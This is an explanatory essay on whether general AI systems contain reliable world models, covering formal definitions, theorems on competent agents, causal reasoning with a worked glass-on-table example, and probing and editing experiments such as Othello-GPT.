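# Do General AI Systems Have Reliable World Models, and Would Those Models Withstand an Adversary?

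## What is a world model, and what would make one reliable?

A world model is an internal model of the possible states of some part of the world and of how actions and events change them. The idea predates artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* begins its history of the concept in 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. AI researchers now use the phrase for purpose-built simulators of games and robots, for video generators, and for whatever inside a chatbot's network produces correct answers about physical things. The last use is contested, because nobody designed a world model into the chatbot's network and one can't be identified simply by looking inside.

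A half-full glass of water stands two centimetres from the edge of a table. An AI system might describe the scene, predict that the glass will stay where it is if nothing touches it, or act by choosing a push that slides it to safety without spilling. It might also answer a "what if" question, such as whether the glass would have fallen if somebody had nudged it three centimetres towards the edge. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Captioning software can describe the glass perfectly but be unable to predict whether it will fall, and a robot arm that has practised one push ten thousand times may fail with a heavier glass.

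Commercial products divide along similar lines. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds 3D world generators, sorts world models into renderers that output images, simulators that output states, and planners that output actions. According to the essay, a model that truly understood how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup from any angle, work out what a push would do to it, and plan how a hand would grasp it.

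### How language and multimodal models learn

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network turns a passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples, and after that use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

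*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) argues that next-token prediction can indirectly teach a network how the world changes, because text is full of events, actions and their consequences. For example, the sentence after "she knocked the glass off the table" is easier to predict if the network has some representation of what happens to falling glasses. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) goes further, suggesting that perhaps the only really dependable way to predict text is to infer the state of the world behind it, simulate how that state changes and describe the result.

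His example shows that a system can produce fluent text without this. In a short story, Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, continued the story with "He will get a top." The continuation stayed on topic and didn't confuse the characters, but it made no sense in the situation. Later models get this story right, but that doesn't settle whether they track the situation or only have better statistics about stories.

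A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video along with text, and some such models also produce them. In a common design, an encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors that the network can process alongside those for words. Images and video add information about shape, position and motion that writers rarely describe. For example, hardly anyone has written out how far a glass slides for each strength of push. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that internet video contains regularities such as the persistence of hidden objects and the rigidity of solid ones, but that these are only implicit in the raw pixels. Most video also has no labels for the actions behind the motion. According to the same article, a generator trained on such video may produce realistic futures but still be a poor simulator, because it fails to preserve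 facts that are out of view.

### Definitions that disagree

Researchers have not settled what "world model" means. *WorldFoundry* (2026) criticizes work on generative world models for lacking a precise, shared conceptual foundation. The disagreement matters in practice because the same network can qualify as a world model under one definition but not another.

The most exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. The environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. For the glass, s would include its position, its weight and how wet the table is, a would be a push of a certain force, and s′ might be "still standing" or "on the floor". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation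 P̂ of this function with a bounded error:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

If the state contains everything that affects what happens next, we can predict the result of any sequence of pushes by feeding each predicted state back into a one-step rule like this. But real agents seldom see the whole state. A camera, for example, shows the glass but not the friction under it. Zhu's formal setting therefore includes a second distribution, p(o | s), which gives the probability of observation o in state s. The agent has to infer the hidden state from its past observations and actions.

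Engineers can build such a model on purpose. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a simulated car race. They recorded 10,000 runs of random driving, trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and trained a second to predict the next compressed frame from the current one, the driver's action and a running memory. A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters steered the car. Using just the compressed frame, it averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding the predictive network's memory raised its average to 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task, though this was only one small game.

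This is an explicit world model, meaning that its makers know where it is and can run it by itself. Language models can be explicit world models too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained one to output the next observation, such as what a computer terminal will display after a command, given the history and the agent's current action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts explicit world models with implicit ones, which are predictive structure inside a network that has no separate dynamics component. If an ordinary chatbot has a world model, it is implicit, and researchers must find it before they can test it.

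*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines when a network contains a world model and when it uses one. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room W into images X, the first half of the network turns the images into internal activity Z, and the second half turns Z into motor commands Y. The candidate world model M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. A person can find that position by looking at the room or by applying some simple function to Z. The network contains M if both methods give the same result, at least to a good approximation. It uses M if the motor commands also depend on M.

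Without further conditions, this definition would admit almost anything, and most of the paper is about ruling out trivial cases. Both maps to M must be simple, since a complicated enough reading function could do all the modelling itself. The model must be "learned", which means that no equally simple function reads M straight from the input. Word co-occurrence counts, for example, already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so a map of cities inside a language model may come more from the text than from the network. The model must also be "emergent", which means that M is not easy to read from the output. If it were, the task would have forced the network to represent M, and finding it inside would be no surprise.

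A "causal" world model is one that the network's output depends on. Li and colleagues' example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive continuations when the experimenters fixed that neuron at one, and negative ones when they fixed it at zero. Finally, a world model may be "local", meaning present for some subjects and absent for others. Li and colleagues speculate that this may be the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

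Cognitive scientists use the term more loosely, though in some ways they require more of a world model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes mental world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". They capture causes and yield predictions. The informal definitions she collects also require the model to be abstract and to produce answers without too much effort.

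These definitions disagree about a program that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves along with the resulting board. The program would satisfy the reinforcement-learning definition because its predictions would be perfect. But Li and colleagues deny that such a table has a model of the game, and it would not meet the cognitive definition because it is neither compressed nor abstract. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan meets the conditions of Li and colleagues, who leave the effects of actions to later work. It does not meet the definition of Richens and colleagues, who distinguish theirs from uses of the term that cover only the state. A full world model includes both the states and how they change, so someone who finds a board position inside a network has found only the first part.

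### From look-up table to simulator

Andreas proposes treating "being a model" as a matter of degree and asking which questions a model can answer. His examples are models of the solar system. Mitchell, in retelling his scheme, ranks a look-up table lowest.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question whose answer somebody has stored | The same question about a planet missing from the table |
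| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be three weeks from now? |
| Orrery, a clockwork model with a crank | How long until the next eclipse? | What would the orbits be if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Gravitational simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Anything outside its equations, such as next week's weather |

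An orrery can predict every eclipse correctly for years without representing gravity. Its maker built the orbits into the gears, so modeling different orbits means taking it apart and cutting new gears. A system that predicts well over a familiar range may work like an orrery or like a simulator, and an observer can't tell which from predictions within that range.

Each step up also requires more. A map needs only a reader with a ruler, whereas a gravitational simulator needs masses, starting positions and a lot of computation. Mitchell points out that all these devices have a human user who asks the question and reads off the answer. Inside a neural network, another part of the same network would have to do this, and how it does so is poorly understood. A network could therefore contain a good map and use it badly. Andreas placed the language models of 2024, which are now several generations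 old, somewhere between maps and orreries, with some movement upward when they could write out intermediate steps or use tools.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The orrery cannot answer a type of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has defined precisely. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls the matching activities seeing, doing and imagining. The example of the glass, with some invented numbers, can show why the levels differ.

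Suppose half of all homes have a toddler. Adults in those homes are careful and leave a glass near the table's edge 10% of the time, while adults in other homes leave it there 90% of the time. In a home with a toddler, a glass near the edge has a 40% chance of breaking that day, and a glass in the middle has a 20% chance. In other homes, the chances are 4% and 2%.

Someone who only observes many tables will find that 7.6% of the glasses near an edge break, compared with 18.2% of those in the middle. The edge looks safer because glasses near an edge are mostly in homes without toddlers. The figures are a sound basis for prediction, so someone who learns that a glass stood near an edge should lower their estimate of the chance that it broke.

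Intervention asks what happens if someone moves the glass, whatever the adults in the home would have done. Pearl writes this with a "do" operator. When the toddler is the only common cause of where the glass stands and whether it breaks, the answer is an average over both types of home, weighted by how common each type is:

P(broken | do(edge)) = ½ × 40% + ½ × 4% = 22%

The same calculation for the middle of the table gives 11%. Moving a glass to the edge therefore doubles its risk of breaking, even though glasses seen at the edge break less than half as often as the others. Someone who did not know, or assume, that toddlers affect both where glasses are placed and whether they break would wrongly conclude that the edge is safer, and further observation would not correct the mistake.

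A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular past case. For example, a glass near the edge of a table has broken in a home with a toddler, and we want to know whether it would have survived in the middle. Even perfect experiments can't settle this, because they show that 40% of such glasses break at the edge and 20% in the middle, but not whether the same glasses would break in both places. If every glass that would break in the middle would also break at the edge, then half of those broken at the edge would have broken anyway. If no glass would break in both places, the middle would have saved them all. So the chance that the middle would have saved this glass is between 50% and 100%, and only knowledge of the mechanism can narrow it, for instance that the toddler pulled off the whole tablecloth.

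Pearl concluded that a system that only fits observed data stays on the first level of his causal hierarchy, however much data it has. Language models fit that description less well than they seem to. They are trained only to predict words, but their training text includes reports of experiments, repair manuals and accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, all of which carry information about interventions. Pearl's hierarchy rules out getting causal answers from associations alone, but researchers still have to test which causal questions a model trained on such text will answer correctly.

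### What "reliable" means

A world model is reliable if its answers are right, to within a stated error and with high probability, over a stated range of ordinary situations and questions. A claim of reliability should therefore specify a domain, a range of questions, an error bound and a frequency. For the glass, the claim might be that, for ordinary drinking glasses on household tables, the model correctly predicts whether a given push makes the glass fall, and where it lands to within five centimetres, in 99 of every 100 cases drawn from ordinary kitchens.

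If any of these is left vague, the claim is easy to overstate. A domain can be much narrower than it looks. Mitchell describes a network that played the Atari game Breakout with apparent skill until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, a change unlikely to trouble a human player. Success on one sort of question is also weak evidence of success on another. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes whether a simulated future is coherent, whether it responds to interventions, and whether it obeys the laws of the domain, and observes that none of these guarantees the others. For example, a model might produce a smooth and consistent video of the glass in which the strength of the push makes no difference.

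A model can meet an error bound and still miss rare events. Suppose a push topples the glass once in 200 tries. A model that puts the chance at zero is wrong by only 0.005, so it meets the definition of Richens and colleagues with ε set at 0.01. If the rare event is dangerous, the bound has to be tighter or set relative to the size of the probability. It also matters whether a model is right 99% of the time per step or per finished answer. If each step of a simulation is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a 100-step simulation is entirely right only about 37% of the time.

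Having a world model and being reliable are separate properties. The tic-tac-toe lookup table makes no mistakes at tic-tac-toe, yet it has no world model in Li and colleagues' sense. A network that does have one can still make mistakes because, as they point out, it may mix the model with heuristics, local rules that work in familiar cases. World models are still worth looking for because a lookup table can cover the few hundred thousand possible games of tic-tac-toe but not every possible kitchen. To be reliable in an unfamiliar kitchen, a system has to use structure that carries over from familiar ones.

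The standard is different when an opponent picks the case, because a model that is right about 99 pushes in 100 still fails if the opponent can find the hundredth.

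## Must a capable general agent have a world model?

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them doesn't need an internal copy of them. Systems trained without an explicit world model have since learned a wide range of tasks, and Richens and colleagues concede that this largely supports his view. But they prove that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

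### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must always see the exact state and be able to get from any state to any other. This last condition rules out an environment where a glass can break permanently, but it allows one where a plastic cup can fall off a table and a robot arm can pick it up and put it back.

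A goal is a sequence of steps. Each step is a state to reach or an action to take, whether immediately, at the next moment or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

The agent is a fixed rule that chooses an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. It counts as competent if, on every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best agent would succeed 80% of the time. The theorem holds for any training method or architecture.

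Suppose an examiner wants to know P, the probability that a gentle nudge sends the cup off the table. The examiner gives the arm a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then nudge the cup 50 times with at most k falls, or press a blue button and then nudge it 50 times with more than k falls. Either way, it returns the cup to its place after each nudge. The arm can't change how often a nudge topples the cup, so it only has to decide which outcome is more likely, and the first button it presses reveals its decision.

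Blue may be the better bet when k is small, but red improves as k rises. A perfect agent switches to red when k reaches the median number of falls, which is close to 50P. If the arm first chooses red at k = 10, the examiner estimates P as (10 − ½)/50, or 0.19. Nobody has to carry out the nudges or look inside the arm. The examiner can recover the whole transition function by repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome.

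An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, because near the median the two bets are almost equally good and the worse one costs little. Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### What a competent agent can fail to know

Each nudge takes up two steps of the goal and the button press takes one, so 50 nudges make a goal of depth 101. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 90. For a transition of probability 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. For a fall with probability 0.01, the bound is √(0.0198/90), or about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the arm could treat the fall as impossible and still stay within the bound.

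A tighter proof would not eliminate this problem. The chance that 50 nudges produce no fall is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so even a perfect agent will bet on no falls, just as it would if the cup were glued down. Its bet first changes at 69 nudges, when at least one fall becomes more likely than none. An agent with δ = 0.1 can keep making the wrong bet up to 74 nudges. Richens and colleagues conclude that at any finite depth there can be rare transitions that a capable agent need not learn. An opponent could try to cause those transitions.

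Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best agent (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 901, it would still have to encode P = 0.5 to within 0.075.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With the procedure's depth setting at 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average. The experiment is good evidence that an examiner can recover a model from choices alone. Because these agents had built explicit models from their experience and planned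 with them, it is no evidence that an agent without an explicit model would form one.

### Agents that need no model

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares only about the result of its next action. To get the cup to the middle of the table in one push, the arm has to know which push is most likely to work, but not whether that push works 9 times in 100 or 90. The either-or questions can't recover that probability, because the arm needs one step to place a bet on the cup and at least one more to settle it. Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure would do better. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so a short-sighted agent's choices are compatible with any value of P.

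Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state. That function could give the same action in every state, so the theorem doesn't establish the idea it is famous for, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

Competence at a single goal, even a distant one, also requires little knowledge. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for one reward contains log₂ m bits of information about the environment for each state, where m is the number of available actions. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, about as much as six characters of plain text, while the world's transition function has 2,000 entries. The theorem depends on the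 variety of goals, since the agent's answer to each new either-or question reveals a little more about the environment.

Brooks is therefore right about some agents. A robot that follows a wall or keeps a cup upright by constant correction can rely on looking. But in the either-or questions, the arm must press a button before the first nudge, so it can't wait to see what happens. It might start with no model and learn P by practising first, but where practice is dangerous or impossible, it needs to know P beforehand.

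Brooks also objected to explicit representations, which the theorem doesn't require. It proves that the agent's policy contains the information, which could be spread over thousands of habits. Richens and colleagues note that the agent might not use this information to plan. Zhu likewise treats world modelling and choosing actions as distinct abilities that don't have to be in separate models. A general agent could therefore be built much as Brooks recommended and still contain a world model in the theorem's sense.

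### Random choices and hidden facts

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but its result requires δ below ½, because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The bound is also weaker. For 50 nudges and δ = 0.1, it rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 when P is 0.5, and from 0.015 to about 0.05 when P is 0.01.

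Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't act at random. Each goal offers only two alternatives, such as the cup falling on each of the next r nudges or surviving each of the next s nudges.

The extension to hidden states is stranger, because competence still requires the agent to know the true transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real state of the world, whether or not the agent can see it, and set no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can move at random and will eventually meet the conditions for every nudge. Only the first choice requires thought, and it depends on P. The agent may even achieve its goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would fail, because an agent to which everything looks alike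 could be optimal while knowing nothing about P. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from bets about future observations, which is closer to a real robot's situation. Suppose the arm's camera can't tell a wet table from a dry one, and a nudge sends the cup over the edge 90% of the time if the table is wet and 10% if it is dry. The arm saw a spill a minute ago in one case and no spill in the other, but the latest image is the same. If its memory doesn't separate the two histories, it must bet the same way in both, and if they are equally common it will win half its bets when it could have won 90%. To achieve low regret on such bets, the agent must therefore remember the spill or something else that distinguishes the two histories.

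Nayebi's theorems assume only that the agent performs well on average over a set of tests, not on every goal, and they allow it to make random choices. The tests determine what the agent must know, so an agent that never has to bet on anything affected by the spill need not remember it.

### When the environment changes

These results concern an agent that receives new goals in a familiar environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent with one goal whose environment changes. They proved that if the agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of interventions, it must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep getting good outcomes despite disturbances, an agent has to know what directly affects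 the outcome, what affects those things, and so on.

The example of homes with toddlers from the previous section shows how the proof works. Glasses seen near a table's edge broke 7.6% of the time, but a glass placed there had a 22% chance of breaking, compared with 11% for one placed in the middle. Suppose an insurer covers a glass whenever its chance of breaking is below 15%. Normally, it should cover glasses near the edge. If it learns that a cleaner will move every glass to the edge, it should refuse, but an insurer who had only the 7.6% figure would still cover them.

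If the cleaner now puts each glass at the edge with probability q and in the middle otherwise, the chance of breaking is 11% + q × 11%, so a well-informed insurer stops selling when q passes 4/11, or about 36%. This switching point gives one equation relating the two causal probabilities. An examiner can work out the causal structure and its probabilities by trying other mixtures of interventions and noting where the insurer's decision changes.

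The conditions are demanding. The agent must have low regret under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable based only on that variable's own value, and under every random mixture of such interventions, though it is told which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The variables must include all common causes, and the proof excludes finely tuned environments in which a variable never alters the expected outcome. The most restrictive condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. An insurer meets this condition if being insured doesn't make its customers more careless, but a robot that moves glasses does not. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, such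 as a factory robot.

The model recovered from an imperfect agent is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

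An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect transition function can leave open which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. For example, an agent might correctly predict that the table and the floor will both be wet without knowing whether the water ran from one to the other. Nayebi finds that, in terms of Pearl's levels, competence at the either-or goals is enough to determine the effects of interventions, provided that choosing an action amounts to intervening. It is generally not enough to determine counterfactuals, such as whether a particular broken glass would have survived elsewhere.

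### Why training might find the true structure

A theorem about competent agents doesn't explain how a network would learn the right model. Many internal arrangements fit the same data, and most don't correspond to anything in the world. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when a network would learn the true one. They assume that a few hidden yes-or-no facts, such as whether the cup is near the edge, generate all the network's data. They say the network has learned the world model if its internal representation recovers those facts, even if their order is different or yes and no are swapped.

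The answer depends on an inductive bias towards simple functions. Zhang and colleagues measure complexity by "degree", roughly the largest number of inputs a function must combine at once. Copying one input has degree one, while checking whether an even number of ten inputs are "yes" has degree ten. For a single task, going straight from input to answer is never more complex than first working out the hidden facts, so a bias towards simplicity does not lead the network to represent them. With many tasks, the network can work out the facts once and reuse them. If there are ten hidden facts, the shared representation is simpler overall if reusing them lowers the tasks' combined degree by more than 100.

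A representation can carry enough information for every task without being the true one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation with enough information is equally complex on average. The true representation is the simplest on average when tasks that are simple in terms of the real facts are somewhat more common than they would be by chance. A learner that minimizes total complexity then recovers the facts as the number of tasks grows without limit.

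Training on internet text plausibly resembles this favourable case, since Zhang and colleagues treat next-token prediction as many prediction tasks at once. But their proof assumes that the data reveal every hidden fact and that training finds the simplest solution. Text leaves out most facts about any given kitchen, and nobody knows how close real training comes to finding the simplest solution.

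The network's design also matters, because a function that is simple for one design can be complicated for another. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the paths of thrown and colliding objects. Replacing some standard operations with straight-line and squaring functions reduced errors at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions fit the training data almost perfectly.

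### Do today's systems meet the conditions?

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. This is a fair summary if "general-purpose" means having a known success rate on many long goals. The theorem doesn't show that a product sold as a general-purpose agent has a reliable model of physical objects. Someone would first have to measure the product's competence on goals involving those objects. The experiment accompanying the theorem covers only the 20-state world.

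What the theorem shows also depends on which environment it is applied to. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The transition function is trivial, because choosing a token just adds it to the text, so an examiner who recovered it would learn nothing about cups. To draw a conclusion about cups, the examiner has to treat the kitchen as the environment and set goals there, even if the model acts only by giving instructions. Kitchens are not fully visible, they change over time, and some of what happens in them is irreversible, so the argument would depend heavily on the theorem's extensions.

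Measuring δ is also difficult. It compares the agent with the best possible one, and the examiner must already know P to work out how well the best agent would do at the cup questions. Finding P is easy in a simulator or a laboratory, where someone can nudge the cup a few thousand times, but much harder for rare events in ordinary homes. Success at other tasks can't replace the missing tests. If an agent reliably completes long programming tasks, Nayebi's results give us reason to expect that it has a good model of the software it works with, but they don't extend to what happens when it nudges a cup.

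A poor score, however, wouldn't prove that the agent lacked the knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have a good world model and plan badly with it. The agent would then fail a test based on its choices, but a probe (a small classifier trained to read facts from a network's internal activity) might still find the model.

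## Do language models encode the state of the world, and do they use it?

Behavioural tests can't easily distinguish a poor world model from poor use of a good one, so some researchers examine the network's internal activity to see whether it encodes the state of the world and whether the network's output depends on that encoding.

### Reading a fact and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of a cup in a story. They write several thousand stories, some ending with the cup on the table, and run the model on each. At the last word, they record the vector of internal activity at a chosen layer, one of the stages through which the network processes its input. They then train a probe to tell the "on the table" vectors from the rest. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, adds the results and converts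 the total into a probability:

P(cup on table) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The researchers then test the probe on stories that were not in its training data.

A high score means that the activity contains enough information to recover the cup's position, but the score can be misleading. If the cup is on the table in 90% of the stories, a probe that always answers "on the table" scores 90%. A large probe might also compute the position itself from traces of the words, even if the network did not. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare the score with that of the same probe trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still passes on some information about its input.

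A probe score cannot show that the network uses the fact. To test that, researchers change the activity partway through the computation and let the remaining layers finish. They might push the vector in the direction that the probe associates with "on the table", erase that direction, or paste in activity from another story (called patching). If the model then continues the story as if the cup had moved, its output depends on what they changed. Researchers also make random edits of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance might alter the output.

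*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay in The Gradient by the computer scientist Kenneth Li, illustrates both methods with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two people calling out their moves in the board game Othello, but can't see the board. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves itself. One day a player finds birdseed on the windowsill laid out like the current position, which corresponds to a successful probe. A prankster then rearranges the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This corresponds to a successful edit, and it's hard to explain unless the crow uses the seeds to choose its moves.

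### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Each game in the training data was just a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no description of the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so memorized games can't explain the result.

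Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

The researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then checked the network's new top predictions against the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards provide the strongest evidence, because the network could not have learned how to respond to them from any game in its training data.

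Earlier probes could read the board only if they were nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that this was because the probes were trained to label discs as black or white. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe can't reliably identify it as black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same accuracy, 99.5%, in the last layers.

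The new labels also simplified the edits. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier, more elaborate method. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per position. But they found that the network doesn't always derive legal moves from its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and it did so more often towards the end. This is possibly because most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule is enough. Edits to the board still worked in these endgames, so the network seems to use both methods in parallel.

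These experiments didn't show how the network computes the board. Researchers who studied Othello-GPT's inner workings in 2024 found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other rules use the board to predict legal moves. In three of the layers, individual neurons almost perfectly detected about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal. Some neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

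All this work concerned one small model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on about 133,000 championship Othello games and 23.8 million synthetic ones. They compared the models' internal representations with one another rather than relying on probes, and concluded that the results support the idea of an Othello world model. Agreement between models makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network or one probe. But it doesn't show that the models use the representation to choose moves, which the earlier edits did show for the original network.

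Other researchers have since found representations of the board in chess-playing transformers, and the choice of labels has continued to matter. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a puzzle whose constraints sometimes force a placement, and found that the network organized its representation by groups of cells rather than by single cells. A researcher who probed only for single cells could have concluded that the network had no good model of the puzzle.

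### Can local rules add up to a model?

The local rules don't necessarily count against a world model, even though heuristics are usually seen as a substitute for one, because a transformer may have no better way to build a board. A person updates the position after each move, but an eight-layer network can't do this for a 60-move game, because each update would need at least one more layer. It also can't start from the board it worked out one move earlier, because that board is complete only at a late layer, and by then the current board has to be complete too. The network must therefore work out all the squares more or less at once from the list of moves, and many partial rules that correct one another are a reasonable way to do that. Even a textbook program for finding legal moves has to repeat its check for every square.

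Li and colleagues' 2025 definition allows for this because it limits the complexity of the reading function but not of the network's own computation. A single board produced by hundreds of rules meets the definition if later layers use it to choose moves.

How far the learned rules extend is still in dispute. If a short description could generate all of them, they would amount to an algorithm written out in parallel and should work on any position, whereas a collection of whatever helped in common positions will fail in some rare ones. Othello-GPT's error rate is only one in 10,000, but a short program that applied the rules of the game would make no errors. Its success on impossible boards is some evidence that its rules extend beyond common positions, though those edits tested only how it uses a board, not how it works one out from unusual moves.

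Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, propose studying separate capacities, such as representing the environment, tracking one's place in it and using both to act, instead of asking whether a network "has" a world model. They also cite evidence that sequence models tend to group states that allow the same next moves. This grouping would help predict moves but could blur real differences between board positions.

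### From games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, where the board determines every legal move. Text is messier, and much of what it describes has no effect on the next word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a survey of research on the internals of language models, describes edits that nevertheless worked in a large commercial system. Researchers found a direction in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." This shows that the model had a concept of the bridge that could affect its output, but not that it kept a record of where things are.

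In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to find the latitude and longitude of places and the periods of historical events inside Llama-2, a general language model. Word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough map, so their results should be compared with what a probe can recover from those counts, not from a random network. On the scale from look-up table to simulator, what they found is a map. Cities stay in place, so finding their coordinates doesn't show whether a language model can track things that move.

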